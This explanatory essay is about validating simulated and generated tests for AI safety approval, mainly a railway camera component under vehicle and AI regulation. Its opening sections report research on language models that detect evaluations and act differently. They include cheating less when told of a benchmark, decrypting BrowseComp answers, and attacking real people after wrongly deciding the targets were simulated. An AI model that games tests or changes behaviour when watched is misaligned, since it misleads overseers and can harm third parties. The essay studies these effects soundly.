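A language model may notice that a generated story is too neat, infer that it is being tested, and act differently, so its behaviour in the test may not predict its behaviour in use. This is a form of the sim-to-real gap that the model itself helps to create. A camera component does not add to the gap in this way, because it processes a generated snowstorm and a real one alike if the pixels are the same.

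The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several signs that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that in 96% of the runs of one pre-deployment test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

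The 96% is the share of runs in which the model raised the question, whether or not it decided that the answer was yes or behaved differently as a result. It would also be useful to know how often the model raises the same question in ordinary use. If it did so in 90% of real tasks, the 96% would suggest a suspicious model more than an unrealistic test.

Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to behaviour. Investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. In Anthropic's own safety report, 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the report for not estimating whether awareness of being tested made the model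 behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because a railway can't correct a test result for an effect of unknown size and direction.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick test, described as tentative, of whether telling a model that it is being evaluated changes its behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 received a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. That fell to 7% when a line added at the start said the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

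*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tasks were long, and the agent had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well when they think someone is watching would be expected to do better there. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

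The two results may be compatible. The line in the first experiment announced a test and mentioned that it measured behaviour, so a model could easily infer the rest. Hsu and Arnesen's explanation also accounts for their surprising gap. A refund agent that meets a locked account might misidentify the scenario as a test of persistence, when the tester wants it to stop. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. When a model recognises a test, the results can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, and testers need to find out what purpose the model infers.

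A model's awareness that it is being tested can also invalidate tests of ability. BrowseComp is a public test of finding obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A correct answer obtained this way does not show that the model can search.

Mistaking a real situation for a simulated one is more dangerous than the reverse. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in cases where, when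 asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was artificial. That seems right, since a model that acts harmfully whenever it believes people are simulated will harm real people when that belief is wrong.

### Tests built from real conversations

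One response is to make invented scenarios more convincing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to do this, along with 70 new scenarios. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes giving Petri's auditor a tool for writing more lifelike messages. Single messages became harder to tell from real ones, but whole conversations did not become more realistic. They were still recognizable as invented because of their story structure and harmful premise.

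A harmful premise can make a model suspect a test, and this is hard to fix because the premise is the reason for running the test. For example, few refund agents will ever find proof of embezzlement in a customer's file, so a model that finds it has good grounds for suspicion, however natural the wording is.

The other response is to start from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, takes conversations that people have had with an existing model, with steps to protect their privacy, and has a new model write the next reply. Because the conversations are a representative sample, the paper can treat coverage largely as a matter of replaying enough of them and reliably spotting bad replies. The sample supplies an operational profile, as described in the previous section, without anyone having to list the conditions. Using real conversations also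 removes most of the clues that a test is under way.

OpenAI tried this with GPT-5.4 and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. For kinds of bad behaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A set of deliberately difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. This is some of the best evidence that a generated test can predict behaviour in use, but it concerns the direction of fairly large changes, which is easier to predict than a rate.

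Replaying past conversations reveals little about rare events, as the rule of three implies, and OpenAI considers traditional tests better for rare but severe dangers. Past conversations also contain only what people have already asked, so they would not include a new kind of fraud against the refund agent.

Outsiders who don't have a company's private conversations can use WildChat, a public collection. OpenAI found it a rough but useful substitute, even though its conversations were two to three years older than the use they were meant to predict. The predictions were worst for technical work and for agents, where use has changed most.

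Agents are difficult to test by replay, even with recent data. The earlier turns of a replayed conversation contain the old model's actions, so the new model doesn't face the consequences of its own, just as a steering model tested on a recording never drifts out of its lane. If a new refund agent cancels a ticket that the old one left alone, the recording can't show what the booking system would have done next. The tester has to restore the files and databases to their state at that moment or simulate them. If the simulation returns an impossible booking, it gives the model another clue that it is being tested.

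## Using fixed sets and generators in approval

A safety authority has to approve the component before the railway can rely on it in passenger service. No single kind of test gives the authority all the information it is looking for. It needs to know whether the component misses few enough people. It also wants to compare suppliers on scenes that none of them has trained on, and to learn quickly about hazards that no test included.

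| Kind of test | Main use in approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed public set | Comparing components on identical examples | Developers can train on it |
| Generator | Fresh examples of rare or dangerous conditions | Results depend on the generator |
| Track test | Checking real sensors and brakes in chosen scenes | Slow, with few scenes |
| Field data | Measuring failure rates and finding surprises | Rare events may take years to appear |

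The authority could therefore use a fixed set to reject weak components and a generator to test the remaining components in listed conditions. It could then repeat a sample of the generated scenes on a track, including some that the components passed, and monitor the components in service.

### The driving-test proposal

In 2025 the National Academies committee proposed something like a driving test for self-driving cars. A car would demonstrate a set of skills live to a qualified observer, in different light and weather. Difficult cases often need a particular arrangement of vehicles and people, so the committee wants them staged at specialised sites such as Mcity. It judged that physical sites alone could never cover enough conditions, so developers would also need digital twins, detailed simulations of a particular system and its surroundings.

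The sites would then also be used to check the simulations. The committee gives the example of radar, which sometimes detects "ghost" objects because of reflections. If a real radar detects a ghost car beside a metal barrier and its digital twin does not, simulated tests will leave out a possible cause of sudden braking. The railway could run a similar check by placing dummies on a closed track, simulating each scene, and comparing what the component detects on the track with what it detects in the simulation.

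The committee also wants an independent, publicly funded body to publish safety results regularly, as other bodies do for crash tests. Companies would have to report crashes and near misses caused by a system misreading its surroundings. A technical committee would use these reports to update and randomise the test scenarios, which would keep the test relevant and make it harder to design a system for particular cases.

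If the body updated the scenarios after incidents, recent failures would appear more often in the test than in operation, so the body would have to weight the results by an operational profile. The test would also change from year to year, which would make it hard to tell whether components had improved.

When the authority gets involved can also affect what evidence it can ask for. According to the National Academies, the US Federal Aviation Administration generally joins the development of a safety system early, while the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, more often joins near the end. An authority that joins late can reject a simulator, but may be too late to ask for the real measurements that would have shown whether the simulator was any good.

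### The precedent of UN Regulation 157

The committee's precedent is UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver steering. A car with such a system has to pass a standard set of scenarios to get type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model.

One scenario is a slower car cutting in ahead. The system must avoid a collision if the other car keeps a steady speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and

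T > v / (2 · 6) + 0.35

where T is the time to collision, in seconds, as the other car enters the lane, and v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared. Braking at a rate a removes a speed difference v over a distance of v²/(2a), and dividing by v turns that distance into a time, v/(2a). The other 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before the brakes take full effect.

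If the approaching car is 10 metres per second faster, T must exceed 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 12 metres. A system that crashes after a cut-in at 15 metres fails, but a crash after a cut-in at 8 metres does not break this rule.

The formula defines a family of tests, and the testing body chooses the exact speeds and gaps, so a manufacturer can't prepare for just one test. This works well for lane keeping because few kinds of situation arise on motorways and physics determines which collisions are avoidable. It would be much harder to write a formula for how visible a person in a snowstorm must be before a camera should detect them.

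### The UN rules of 2026

The UN's forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. It approved two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 covers type approval, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to begin adopting some or all of such a regulation in its national rules, but may decline if it gives a reason in writing.

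Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The earliest it could enter into force is therefore the end of January 2027.

The forum's session reports, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), describe rules that rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, defines a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must combine simulation with track and road tests. Their simulation tools must be credible, and they must understand the tools' limitations.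 Authorities may demand audits, demonstrations or further tests.

The idea of judging a simulator's credibility predates these rules. UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, has an annex of principles for judging credibility (text on EUR-Lex). The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles also include criteria for assessing results from virtual tools.

How demanding the new rules are will depend on how authorities apply them. While the forum was drafting them, the engineering association SAE proposed letting assessors name situations missing from a manufacturer's tests and request evidence about them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of every simulation tool. Both proposals would help an authority that suspects a manufacturer of choosing convenient test scenes. The forum may adopt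 the draft guidance on interpreting the rules in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Authorities can also use ISO/PAS 34506, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, which ISO published in October 2026 and which sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists three levels of qualification: how the environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it.

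The specification does not cover the validation of individual models, such as the model of one sensor. This is a significant gap because one unrealistic sensor model can spoil a test, as the overly clean simulated lidar did in the experiments with a model car. Checking the whole environment might reveal such a fault, but an authority would do well to ask for evidence on each sensor model too.

### The EU AI Act and the NIST drafts

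The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not require a specific test either. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. It also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their operating environment.

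The two articles call for different test data, because a representative sample of a year's operation on the railway contains too little snow to measure robustness. The Act itself sets no minimum accuracy for either.

These obligations do not apply yet because amendments now in force, summarised in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed them. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Annex III includes systems used in employment and education, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the necessary standards, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains.

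The Act leaves trains and cars mostly to existing rail and vehicle law, and the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes further rules under those laws. The railway's supplier therefore won't have to meet Articles 10 and 15 directly on either date.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a "zero draft" on testing and evaluation, a preliminary text for standards bodies to develop. NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes a general framework without specific methods, because the methods are changing too quickly. It treats results as valid only for a limited time. Evaluators would have to report what they could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, and how far the results will still apply if conditions change. For example, a supplier whose test contained no wet snow would have to disclose that.

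In August 2026 NIST still listed this text as an outline. If it goes forward, a US committee will propose it to the international bodies ISO and IEC, which may change it considerably. A separate document, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was open for comment until October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. That suits a railway with unusual hazards, but two railways could easily get results that nobody can compare.

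### Shared tools in US defence

The US Department of Defense already gives its testers shared software through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability. This includes the Natural Robustness Toolkit, which redraws photographs as another sensor would record them. Teams can use it to apply the same camera model to their own pictures instead of each writing one.

Sharing a tool saves work and removes some accidental differences, but teams would also have to agree on the photographs, the settings and the scoring for their results to be comparable. For example, if one team adds haze up to a strength of 1.0 and another goes up to 2.5, their average scores cannot be compared.

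### What a reference generator would need

None of these rules and drafts sets up a generator that every supplier must use. If the railway authority built one, it would first have to publish numbered versions and keep the old ones running. A small change to how the program draws shadows could alter every score, so a result would be hard to interpret without the version number. For a learned generator, each version would have to include the exact trained model.

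The authority would also have to document each parameter's unit and range, how often each value occurs, and which values depend on each other. For snow, that includes the visibility in metres and whether snow also settles on people's clothing. Critics could also use this list to see what is missing.

The authority can keep the generator's random seed secret until the test is over, then release it so that suppliers can recreate the scenes and dispute any errors. To prove that it did not pick a seed to favour somebody, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the seed beforehand. Anyone can calculate the hash from the seed, but nobody can practically recover a long random seed from the hash. The authority should also store the scenes, because different computers sometimes produce slightly different images from the same seed.

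Giving all suppliers the same secret scenes also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose component A misses 30 people in 3,000 scenes and component B misses 45, with 20 of the misses in common. If the components were tested on separate random sets of scenes, the standard error of the difference would be about 8.6 misses, so a difference of 15 could well be chance. On the same scenes, the 20 shared misses cancel out, leaving 10 unique to A and 25 unique to B, and the standard error falls to about √35, or 5.9. The difference is then about 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that A is better.

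Even with fresh seeds for each test, an unacceptable component can pass by chance if its supplier can keep trying. Under the earlier rule, which allows at most 22 misses in 3,130 scenes, a component with an unacceptable miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. If its supplier can try ten times with new scenes, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The authority would have to limit attempts and count the failed ones.

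To compare results from different years, the authority needs anchor cases, a set of scenes that stays the same and that suppliers never see. Suppose that in 2027 components miss on average 4% of people in both the anchor scenes and that year's new scenes. In 2028 they miss 3% in the anchor scenes and 5% in that year's new scenes. The anchor results suggest that components improved and that the new scenes in 2028 are harder than those in 2027. From the new scenes alone, components would seem to have got worse.

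Someone may also have leaked the anchors. The authority can check by running a typical component saved from 2027 on the 2028 scenes. If it misses about 6%, the new scenes are harder, which can happen without anyone intending it, as in the rebuilt ImageNet. If it misses only 4%, the new scenes are no harder for that component, and the improvement on the anchors looks suspicious.

Finally, the authority would need a public record of checks against real data, condition by condition. An invented extract might look like this:

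| Condition | Scenes run both ways | Real misses | Real misses that the generator reproduced | Use in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, visibility 600 m | 200 | 20 | 15 | Counts towards the result |
| Heavy snow | 40 | 8 | 2 | Suggests track tests only |
| Mud on the lens | 0 | – | – | None yet |

The full record would also list failures that occurred only in the generator, along with the camera and the component in each check. A new type of camera could make the old checks irrelevant.

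### Cost, tuning and shared blind spots

Such a generator would be expensive, mostly because of the real-world checks. These require waiting for snow, closing a track and setting out dummies, and must be repeated when cameras change. Sharing the cost makes sense for cars, which have many manufacturers. A national railway with two suppliers might not be able to justify the expense, and would do better to join with other railways or borrow a road simulator's weather models. Public funding, which the National Academies propose, would also keep the generator from depending on the companies whose systems it tests.

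Tuning is harder to prevent. A secret seed hides the test scenes but not their style, so a supplier with the published generator can make millions of similar scenes for training. Training on them could raise its component's score, much as training on LAION-C's distortions did. Some of this training would be useful, since training on altered images also helped a real car in bad weather. It becomes a problem when scores rise only on the generator's scenes. The authority can check for this by also testing on real images and on a second generator from an independent team. If a new version of a component gains ten points on the reference generator but none on the real images or the second generator, the authority should not count the gain.

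The most serious objection to a common generator is that anything its makers overlook may become a weakness in every approved component. If the authority's generator contains nobody lying down and suppliers test with nothing else, all their components may handle such people badly. When suppliers design their own tests, some may include people lying down even if others forget them. Authorities should therefore treat the generator as a minimum and still require each supplier to look for other hazards itself, as the UN's safety cases allow. SAE's proposal to let assessors ask about untested situations would also help, though neither measure will find a hazard that nobody thinks of.

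A common generator is useful once somebody reports such a hazard. The National Academies want regulators to enforce post-incident upgrades to systems already in use. If a driver reports a near miss with a worker on a low inspection cart, the authority can add the cart to the generator and run every approved component on thousands of new scenes. It could learn within days which other trains may need to slow down, while a track crew checks whether the simulated cart matches what a real camera records.
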